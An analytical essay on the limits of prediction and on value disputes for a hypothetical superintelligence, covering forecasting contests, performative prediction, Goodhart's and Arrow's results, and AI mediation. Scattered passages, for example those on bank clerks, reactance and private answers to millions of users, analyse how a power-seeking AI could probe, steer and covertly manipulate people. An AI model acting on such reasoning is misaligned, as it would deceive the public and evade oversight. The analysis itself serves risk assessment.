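*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, which tested how well anyone could predict the course of individual lives. The organisers gave every team the same data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large US city around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine through home visits and interviews with parents, children and teachers.

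The teams had to predict six things about the family when the child was fifteen: the child's grades, the child's grit, material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. They could train their models on the outcomes for half the families. The organisers then scored the models on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using

*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

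A perfect model has an *R*² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an *R*² of 0. The best of 160 entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is less than 3% smaller.

A simple model with four variables predicted nearly as well as the winning entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. Although the teams used a wide range of methods, their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, and nearly all of the teams made poor predictions for the same families. This suggests that the data was the main limit, though all the teams could also have shared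 a weakness that a better forecaster would not have.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate these two possibilities. Imagine a group of children whose families gave identical answers to every question. Their grades would still differ, and no forecaster with only those answers could tell them apart. The best possible prediction for each child is the group's average. So

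prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

where irreducible error is the spread of grades around the group's average, and learning error is the gap between that average and what the model predicted, with both squared and averaged over all the children. A better forecaster can reduce only the learning error.

To find out why the best model had failed, the researchers held 114 interviews with 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the prediction. The model predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He went to school online and had been working in the basement that term, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A girl called Lola got 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. When her mother was in trouble, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school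 each morning, but the surveys had no question about neighbours like that. Hennessey reported 1.25 instead of 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, which did not show how badly they fought.

A superintelligence with the same survey answers could not have known about the basement or the neighbour. But the error is irreducible only for a given set of data and a given gap between the data and the outcome. An AI that read the family's messages might have learned about both, and one forecasting a week ahead could have used much fresher information. More surveillance would lower the irreducible error. It would not have helped with Bella, another of the children, whose father died unexpectedly after the last survey the model could use.

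Learning error was probably large as well. The teams had 12,942 variables but only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if each variable had only two possible answers, there would be 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Greater intelligence could reduce this error, mainly by bringing in knowledge from outside the survey, but nobody knows by how much. The interviewers found no short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions accurate.

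A different kind of data may allow better predictions. In the 2025 study *Large language models predict cognition and education*, language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict these two outcomes about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The results come from one generation in one country, but they are a reason not to treat the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge as a general limit on prediction.

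A government or a would-be ruler often needs to predict whole populations, where accidents such as Charles's video games partly cancel out. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, tested how well social scientists could do this during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In May 2020, 86 teams received just over three years of monthly US data on twelve measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast for the next twelve months. In November, 120 teams made new forecasts with the latest data.

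The study compared the scientists' forecasts with three crude methods: assuming the historical average, letting the series drift at random from its last value, and extending a straight line. In the first round, the scientists reliably beat all three methods in only one of the twelve series, and they were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public. In the second, they reliably beat all three in five series but forecast polarisation worse than the straight line did. Teams did better if they knew the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

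The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to forecast, and the second round suggests that forecasts improve with newer data and a shorter time horizon. The study is good evidence that an expert can explain a trend without being able to predict it, but it can't show how well a much better forecaster would have done. AI systems now compete with the best human forecasters, so there is some evidence on that question.

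### Are the best human forecasters near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the Fragile Families paper with many others, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks, because in many others the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They admit that this prediction is not quite precise, since it is unclear how much to allow for minor human faults such as overconfidence.

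The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people chosen for an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly better than the best model tested, GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101. This score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and always saying 50% gets 0.25.

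By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, collects recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of superforecasters (*p* = 0.41), meaning that luck alone could easily produce a gap of the size observed. It ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, which often need judgement about one-off events.

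Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious:

- The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. The institute itself says that this becomes less reliable with time.
- Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated little. In randomised trials, teams have done better than individuals.
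- Many questions have little to do with what decision-makers ask, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.
- Some systems may be copying. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

The worry about copying has some support. *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench scores, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably did better. An AI that only repeats the price matches a crowd of people without adding to what they know.

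The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first of these problems by having professionals compete with AI bots on new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest figures. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time (*p* = 0.935).

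| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Did professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which Good Judgment had cited in its own favour, has disappeared, though four of the ten professionals still ranked ahead of every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate open competition, bots held first place and four more of the top ten places on 20 August 2026. De Neufville (2026) reported those standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and withdrew an opinion from the year before that language models could not compete with the best people. De Neufville has worked with Preseen, a company that builds such bots.

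Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has survived so far, since the bots have drawn level with a professional team but have not clearly beaten one. Their explanation, that people are already near the irreducible error, is less secure. If it is right, AI should stop improving once it catches up with people rather than pull ahead, but the evidence at the moment of catching up would look the same either way. Scott Alexander, a writer who follows forecasting closely, estimated from Metaculus data in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month on the site's rating scale. On that trend, they should be well ahead of the best people by the middle of 2027. Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive reply to this claim. He expects a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two.

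A growing AI lead over live professional teams would show that people had not been at the limit of prediction. Several years without a lead, while the same AI models kept improving at other work, would be evidence of a ceiling. Establishing either result will take many questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring score. Narrowing that to one point either side would take about thirteen times as many questions, assuming the same variation between them.

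A quicker test is to average the bots' forecasts with the professionals'. If the average is more accurate than either group's forecasts alone, then each group captured something the other missed, and neither has reached the limit. It would also help to compare results by how far ahead the forecasts look. Metaculus's tournament questions resolve within months, so a tie on them is little evidence about forecasts of the next decade. People and bots could be equally close to the limit for next month's election and still differ greatly in how well they predict a new political movement.

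Progress in AI already looks like an exception. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts deny that this reveals a special weakness. But when forecasters miss in the same direction year after year, at least some of the error should be correctable, so people probably haven't reached the limit of prediction on every subject.

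Even if accuracy hits a ceiling, AI would change what forecasting can do because it is so cheap. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It estimated 7% in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, so people do it only for important questions. An AI with no better judgement could forecast how each of ten thousand officials would vote and update every forecast daily.

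### Predicting what an action would do

Nearly all of these results concern questions like "will this happen?" A planner needs a conditional forecast, such as "if the city imposes a curfew, will robberies fall?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats conditional forecasts as the next big test for AI. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

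Conditional forecasts are harder to score because most of the conditions never come true. If forecasters make one prediction about each of 1,000 proposed policies, and each policy has a 10% chance of adoption, they can score only about 100 of the predictions. For the other 900, nobody finds out what would have happened. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in such cases, which is one reason they have been slow to offer these questions.

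A correct conditional forecast can also give bad advice. Suppose that cities impose curfews only when crime is already getting worse. In those cities robberies rise the following year with a probability of 60%, with or without a curfew. In calmer cities the probability is 20%, again with or without one. A perfect forecaster would say:

- if a city imposes a curfew, robberies will rise with a probability of 60%
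- if it does not, they will rise with a probability of 20%

Both forecasts would score as well as any forecast could, but a mayor who read them would conclude that curfews cause robberies. In this example, curfews have no effect. The mayor wants a causal forecast, which compares the same city with and without the curfew, but only one of those versions will ever exist.

One remedy is to add the missing conditions. A forecaster could ask about cities with rising crime and a curfew, cities with rising crime and no curfew, and so on, then compare like with like. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would work through but an AI could for a modest fee. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the list omits a condition that matters, and for wicked problems people disagree about what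 belongs on the list.

The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to measure causal forecasting with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, play on from that point many times, and compare the range of results with and without the change. This should show whether an AI can tell a cause from a coincidence when researchers can check the right answer. It wouldn't measure how much the AI knows about a real city, or how well it can predict people who change their plans after reading its forecast, because players in a saved game don't do that.

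An AI seeking power would also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a bank clerk would report a strange request. But it could make many such requests, learn within days which ones worked, and adjust the rest, while a mayor who changes how schools teach may wait twenty years for the result. The AI could not practise an open bid for control this way, because people who had seen one attempt fail would be ready for the next.

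## What happens when people react to the prediction or the policy?

If a city announces that it expects robberies around the station on Saturday night, some residents will stay at home, the police will send more patrols, and the robberies may not happen. A system is reflexive when its members change their behaviour in response to a prediction or policy about them. Almost every wicked problem involves reflexivity. A sceptic could argue that a superintelligence would be worse at predicting societies than the weather, because every forecast or policy it announced would change people's behaviour.

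### Three classic warnings

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one policy may fail under another, because their behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. This is now called the Lucas critique. For example, in data from the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists thought governments could accept a little more inflation in exchange for more jobs. But the pattern had formed while people expected fairly steady prices. Once workers and firms expected inflation, they allowed for it when they set wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. In 1975 the United States had inflation of about 9% and unemployment of 8.5%.

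Goodhart's law is about the measures a policy uses. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. In Britain, for example, the money supply had seemed to move with inflation, so in 1980 the government set a series of falling targets for a measure of money called sterling M3. Banks and savers changed how they held money, partly because the government had also relaxed its controls on banks. Sterling M3 grew far faster than the targets allowed, but inflation still fell.

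Campbell's law concerns the people who produce the figures. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more a society bases decisions on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's crackdown on crime. Campbell thought its main effect was on the crime statistics, because police left some crimes out and classed others as less serious. An AI told to minimise recorded robberies would face the same problem.

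Lucas thought economists could still predict a policy's effects if they modeled people's goals and expectations rather than their past habits, and a superintelligence could presumably do that better than they can. Greater intelligence would probably help less with Campbell's problem, because an officer who records a robbery as a lost wallet removes a fact that the planner needs. An AI might catch this by comparing police records with hospital admissions and insurance claims, at least until people learned to adjust those too.

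### Can a published forecast still come true?

Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, raised this doubt before Lucas did. In 1928 he argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change what people did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own targets, begins with Morgenstern.

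Two papers from 1954 showed that this conclusion was too strong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the expected winner or the underdog. Both papers found that a forecast can still be right after people have read it and reacted, provided that the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and that people respond continuously, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in what they do.

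To prove this, let *F* be the forecast and *R*(*F*) the outcome once people have read it, both between 0 and 100. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecast is 100, the outcome can't be higher. So as *F* rises from 0 to 100, the gap *R*(*F*) − *F* starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Because the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero for at least one forecast, and that forecast comes true.

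For example, suppose a park authority publishes a forecast of Sunday's visitors, in thousands, and people who dislike crowds stay away when the forecast is high:

visitors = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

If the authority publishes 100, only 50 come. If it expects the next Sunday to be the same and publishes 50, then 75 come. If it next publishes 75, then 62.5 come, and the forecasts eventually settle at 66.7, the only number at which forecast and outcome match. Solving *F* = 100 − 0.5*F* gives the same answer.

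Suppose people react more strongly, so that the coefficient is 1.2 instead of 0.5. A correct forecast still exists, at 100/2.2, or about 45.5. But copying last Sunday's attendance no longer leads to it, even from a starting point as close as 40.

| Sunday | Forecast if the coefficient is 0.5 | Forecast if the coefficient is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 75 | 37.6 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
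| 5 | 68.8 | 34.1 |
| 6 | 65.6 | 59.0 |
| Correct forecast | 66.7 | 45.5 |

Each revision multiplies the error by the coefficient and reverses its direction. With a coefficient of 1.2, the swings grow until attendance alternates between nobody and 100,000. An authority that knew the rule could publish 45,500 on the first Sunday and be right. It could also work out the rule from the same data the naive authority has, if the response is a straight line. A forecast of 40,000 brought 52,000 visitors and a forecast of 52,000 brought 37,600, and those two points are enough to calculate 45,500 for the third Sunday.

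The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole response rule, including how far people believe the forecast. If half the park's visitors stop paying attention, the coefficient falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the correct forecast rises from 45.5 thousand visitors to 62.5 thousand. An authority that still published 45.5 thousand would get about 73 thousand, and fewer people would believe its next forecast. The result also fails in some settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

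### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the study of this problem in machine learning. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a newer survey, warns against equating the idea with Goodhart's law. One difference is that a performative prediction can become more accurate because people act on it, as in the bank example.

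Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest figures. The park authority did the same when it copied last Sunday's attendance, and retraining can fail in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if

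*ε* < *γ*/*β*

where

- *ε* is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit
- *γ* is a minimum for how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting
- *β* is a maximum for how fast the slope of the error changes when the data or the model changes

For a model that minimises squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so *ε* has to be below 1. In the park, *ε* is the coefficient, so the forecasts settle when it is 0.5 but not when it is 1.2. If people react abruptly, there may be no stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 for ever.

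Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can be calibrated even when people react to its forecasts, if it sometimes chooses between forecasts at random. Calibrated means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. An efficient method finds such forecasts for any pattern of reaction, however abrupt. The algorithms behind the method stay calibrated over many rounds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. So Morgenstern was wrong about calibration, at least in principle. But calibration is a modest standard, and Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can have little value.

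### Learning and steering

Suppose people nearly always go along with what a forecaster says. An event's probability ends up one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but the event is then a coin toss, which gives a poor Brier score of 0.25. The forecaster does best by making people predictable, for example by saying 0%, in which case the event happens 1% of the time and the score is 0.01.

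Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the general point by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error after release = error on today's data + change in error as people react

A forecaster can reduce the first part by learning, as statisticians normally try to do, and the second by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that suits the forecaster. Steering is often the reason for making a prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in order to prevent it. Steering can also be unplanned. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's sociological study of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options. Traders used the formula to decide what options were worth, and this made market prices fit it better.

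Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a company can steer the people who use its service:

*P* = the maximum over all actions *f* of the average distance between *z* and *z*_*f*

Here *z* is what a person does now, *z*_*f* is what the same person would do if the company took action *f*, and the average runs over all users. A company with no performative power can only learn how users behave, but one with a lot of it may gain more by steering them. In the paper's model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can treat each user differently. Power falls when users have alternatives, and in the model it falls to zero with just two companies if their services are interchangeable.

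Researchers have measured a little of this in web search. In an online experiment that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, consistently ranking results lower changed the traffic to the top position by as much as 66%. In their illustration, Google supplies 80% of a site's search visitors, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two places, and the average effect there is a fifth smaller than 66%. Google can then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). But clicking on a link takes little effort, so these figures are weak evidence about whether anyone could steer people into larger decisions.

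### Where a better forecaster would still struggle

The park's visitors followed a simple rule that never changed. A real forecaster has to discover how people react, and data from ordinary use may not show it. If a system has always given similar people the same forecast, nobody can separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of whatever made those people similar. Randomly varying the forecasts would solve this, but a city would then have to publish some forecasts it did not believe. A forecast can also seem wrong because people acted on it, as when a school's early-warning system works and many of the pupils it marked as likely to drop out graduate.

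Heavy use of a forecast makes learning even harder. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that job centres could use to decide which unemployed people need training. In the worst case, people in a trial behave as the model predicted while the rest of the population does the opposite, so the trial makes the model look more accurate than it is. Using German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the paper shows that the more people the centres send on courses, the weaker the guarantee that the model's results will hold for everyone. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the real errors may be much smaller. Methods for calculating valid margins of error for such estimates are also recent, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) is one attempt.

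Opponents are even harder to predict because they can randomise. A guard who tosses a coin each night to decide which of two doors to watch will catch an intruder half the time, however clever the intruder is. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* similarly said that people who base decisions on good randomness become very hard to influence from a distance. But the result of the toss has to stay secret, and an intruder who can read the guard's phone might learn it. If the guard picks doors by instinct instead, the choices will probably be less random than coin tosses.

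People can also mislead a model together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a theorem about a group that plants a rare signal in its data, such as an invisible mark in videos, and always pairs it with the label it wants the model to learn. If the group makes up a share *α* of users, and a share *ξ* of ordinary data already carries the signal, the trick succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*

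If 1% of users take part and the signal occurs naturally once in 10,000 cases, the figure is about 99%. The theorem assumes the company fits its model to whatever data arrive. A superintelligence might well suspect a trick, but it would then have to decide which of its other data to distrust.

Some people also resist because someone is managing them. Psychologists use "reactance" to mean the urge to do something because somebody has tried to prevent it. A teenager who had planned to stay in may go out because of a curfew. People have to notice the attempt to react this way, so reactance would hamper a government that announces its policies more than an AI that hides what it is doing. If people discovered the AI, it might face the resistance all at once.

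### Who gains when people react?

Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers looking for an empty road, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When there are many hermits, people correct their expectations and settle into a stable pattern, so a forecaster can make a correct public forecast if it could have made a correct private one. When nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom people fully believe can make a correct public forecast even if it could not have made a correct private one. For example, it could announce that a bank will fail, and depositors would withdraw their money and make the bank fail, even if nobody could have predicted whether the bank would survive without the announcement.

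Whether reflexivity hinders or helps an agent therefore depends on what the agent wants. A planner who wants to know whether a curfew reduces robberies needs an accurate model of the city, and people's reactions keep making the model inaccurate. An agent that wants depositors to leave a bank, or officials to distrust each other, only needs them to react in the right direction. An AI seeking power could use some unpredictable human reactions to get people to do what it wanted, although proponents of the wickedness objection count such reactions as a difficulty for it.

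This leverage has limits. Steering works best where people want to do what others are doing, which is not the case in many disputes. The job-centre study suggests that when an agent changes people's behaviour a great deal, its old data about them becomes less informative. Morgenstern was right that a forecast needs authority and reach to have much effect, so a brilliant AI that nobody listened to would have little performative power. An AI that millions of people consulted in private would have far more, particularly if it gave them different answers and they rarely compared them.

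Competition between AI systems might limit that power, since people could check one system's advice against another's. But in Hardt and colleagues' model, performative power falls to zero with two interchangeable services only because the companies compete for users. Two copies of the same AI that pursue the same goal might not compete, even if different companies sell them.

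## Can an AI settle a dispute about values?

Shopkeepers and parents could agree on every fact about a teenage curfew and still disagree about whether to have one. Their dispute might end if someone found a correct answer that both sides accepted, if both sides accepted a fair procedure for deciding, or if enough people changed their minds. Greater intelligence would probably help more with some of these than with others.

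### Could a superintelligence find moral truths?

Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. In their view, slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it, and the people who turned against it had discovered a moral truth. A superintelligence might discover more such truths, because it would know more facts, notice contradictions that people overlook, and follow arguments that no philosopher has had time to work out.

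It would have trouble confirming what it found, though. Mathematicians also work without experiments, but they agree on what counts as a proof, and a computer can check one. Moral arguments usually start from judgements about particular cases, and careful people start from different ones. A parent may think a city must never confine innocent teenagers to stop guilty ones, while a shopkeeper may think this is acceptable if the confinement is mild. Neither has necessarily made a mistake in logic, and an AI that learned about morality from human writing would have learned both judgements.

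Anti-realists think there are no objective moral truths for an AI to find. Some hold that a moral statement expresses an attitude, and others that it is true only relative to the values of a person or a culture. An AI could still tell a parent what she would want if she knew all the facts and had removed the contradictions from her own values. That would settle the dispute only if everyone's values agreed after the same corrections, and nobody knows whether they would.

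Levine sees problems for AI whether or not value questions have right answers. If values are only wants, a machine that feels nothing has no wants that should count, so people have to decide together. A computer could try to satisfy as many wants as possible, but some people want terrible things. If there are right answers, a machine could in principle calculate them with less bias than a person, but philosophers still disagree about which rule it should apply. Levine also doubts that good moral reasoning follows a rule at all, since people often judge a school or a market as a whole.

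Even if realists are right and the AI has the correct answer, people need a reason to believe it. People can come to trust an AI that designs bridges by seeing that its bridges stay up. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people depend on such feedback. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the accurate AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so the bad adviser did at least as well as the good one. Nobody can reveal the right answer to a moral question afterwards, so people would have little way to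 tell a wise moral adviser from a confident bad one.

Surprising verdicts would be the hardest to accept. Suppose a superintelligence concluded that parents have no right to favour their own children. It might have found a moral truth, or its training might have given it strange values, and people would find it hard to tell which. Many people would also want to understand why something is right before acting on it, and they might not be able to follow the explanation.

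Finding moral truths would not necessarily make an AI good either. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Some moral realists reply that anyone who truly understands a moral truth will want to act on it. But people often know that something is wrong and do it anyway, so it would be rash to rely on moral insight to prevent a takeover.

### Arrow's theorem

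Societies mostly settle disputes without agreeing on the right answer. They vote, or let an elected council decide, and the losers put up with the result because they accept the procedure. It might seem that a superintelligence could design a perfect procedure, but there is a mathematical limit on what any procedure can do. Take three residents who rank three measures against street crime:

| | Shopkeeper | Parent | Teacher |
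|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | curfew | patrols | youth clubs |
| Second choice | patrols | youth clubs | curfew |
| Third choice | youth clubs | curfew | patrols |

Two of the three prefer the curfew to patrols, two prefer patrols to youth clubs, and two prefer youth clubs to the curfew. Whatever the city picks, a majority would rather have something else. If the city votes first between two of the measures and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins. So whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result, and an AI that only drew up agendas could have a good deal of power.

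In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of counting gets rid of the problem entirely. He considered every method that takes people's rankings of three or more options and turns them into one ranking for the group, and he asked for five things:

- The method works for any rankings people might have.
- The group's ranking is consistent: if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
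- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always become the group's.

No method satisfies all five conditions. Majority votes between pairs fail on consistency, as the three residents show. Giving points for each place fails the fourth. Suppose a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. Three residents rank the curfew first, patrols second and youth clubs third, and two rank patrols first, youth clubs second and the curfew third. Patrols win with 7 points to the curfew's 6. If those two then move youth clubs to the bottom, the curfew wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the curfew against patrols.

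The theorem applies to a superintelligence just as it does to a town clerk, because it covers every possible method, however clever the user is. But it only rules out a method that works for all possible rankings, and many real disputes contain no cycle. If everyone agrees that the options run from lenient to strict, and each person prefers options nearer to their own ideal, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent result. A mediator who got residents to agree on what they were arguing about could therefore make a vote work better, even if they still wanted different things.

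A rule that always follows one person's ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. Arrow's theorem therefore makes it harder for an AI to combine many people's preferences fairly, but doesn't prevent an AI from imposing its own.

### Using more than rankings

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that Arrow's result depends on how little information rankings contain. The shopkeeper's ranking doesn't tell anyone how much worse the youth clubs would be than the curfew. Suppose that somebody could score how good each measure would be for each resident, from 0 to 10 on a common scale:

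| | Shopkeeper | Parent | Teacher | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curfew | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Patrols | 8 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Youth clubs | 5 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 5 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle no longer matters. Youth clubs win whether the city wants the highest total or the best outcome for the worst-off resident. Rules like these can meet suitable versions of Arrow's other conditions.

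A superintelligence might estimate the scores far better than a council could, from what people say, buy and do. But no measurement establishes that the parent's 9 means as much as a shopkeeper's 9 would. In other cases, one measure will have the highest total and another the best lowest score, and choosing between them is another dispute about values. People who know that their scores count also have a reason to exaggerate. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists both the difficulty of comparing people and the risk of exaggeration as drawbacks of adding up welfare. Rankings leave less room for exaggeration, but Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that can choose among three or more options will sometimes reward a voter for lying, unless one voter always decides the outcome.

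Bargaining also avoids the theorem, because it adds new options. If a curfew is worth £300 a month to the shopkeepers and avoiding it is worth £200 to the parents, the shopkeepers could pay the parents £250 and both groups would be better off. An AI that searched through thousands of such deals might find some that no human negotiator would think of. But the parents might reply that the shopkeepers have no right to a curfew, or that they don't sell their children's freedom. A better search for bargains won't help much when people refuse to put a price on something.

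### What AI mediators and rule-makers have done

Researchers have tested AI as a designer of rules and as a mediator. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI design a rule for sharing money in a game. Four players each received some coins, often in unequal amounts, and chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and was then divided among the players. If everyone gets an equal share, a player who puts in one coin gets only 0.4 back from it, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

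The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as people did. An AI then tried out sharing rules on these simulated players and kept the ones that won votes. Its final rule paid players mostly by the fraction of their own coins they had put in, which favoured those who had started with little. It gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. New human players tried this rule and a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

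| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back what their own coins earned | 60.8% |
| Payment by fraction of coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 63.3% |

The AI's rule also won 57.2% of votes against a rule that a similar AI had designed for simulated players who cared only about their own winnings, so data about real people seems to have helped. But people always voted between two rules, which avoids the cycles in majority preference that three options can produce. The researchers had also decided in advance that a majority vote was the right measure of success. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) argues that every AI application contains political and value-laden decisions like this one.

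The Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team presented in 2024, is designed to write statements that a divided group can agree on. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a standard voting method to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements. Members vote on these, write criticisms and receive a revised set. According to Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the system's creators, the simulated election based on predicted rankings contributed most to how highly people rated the statements.

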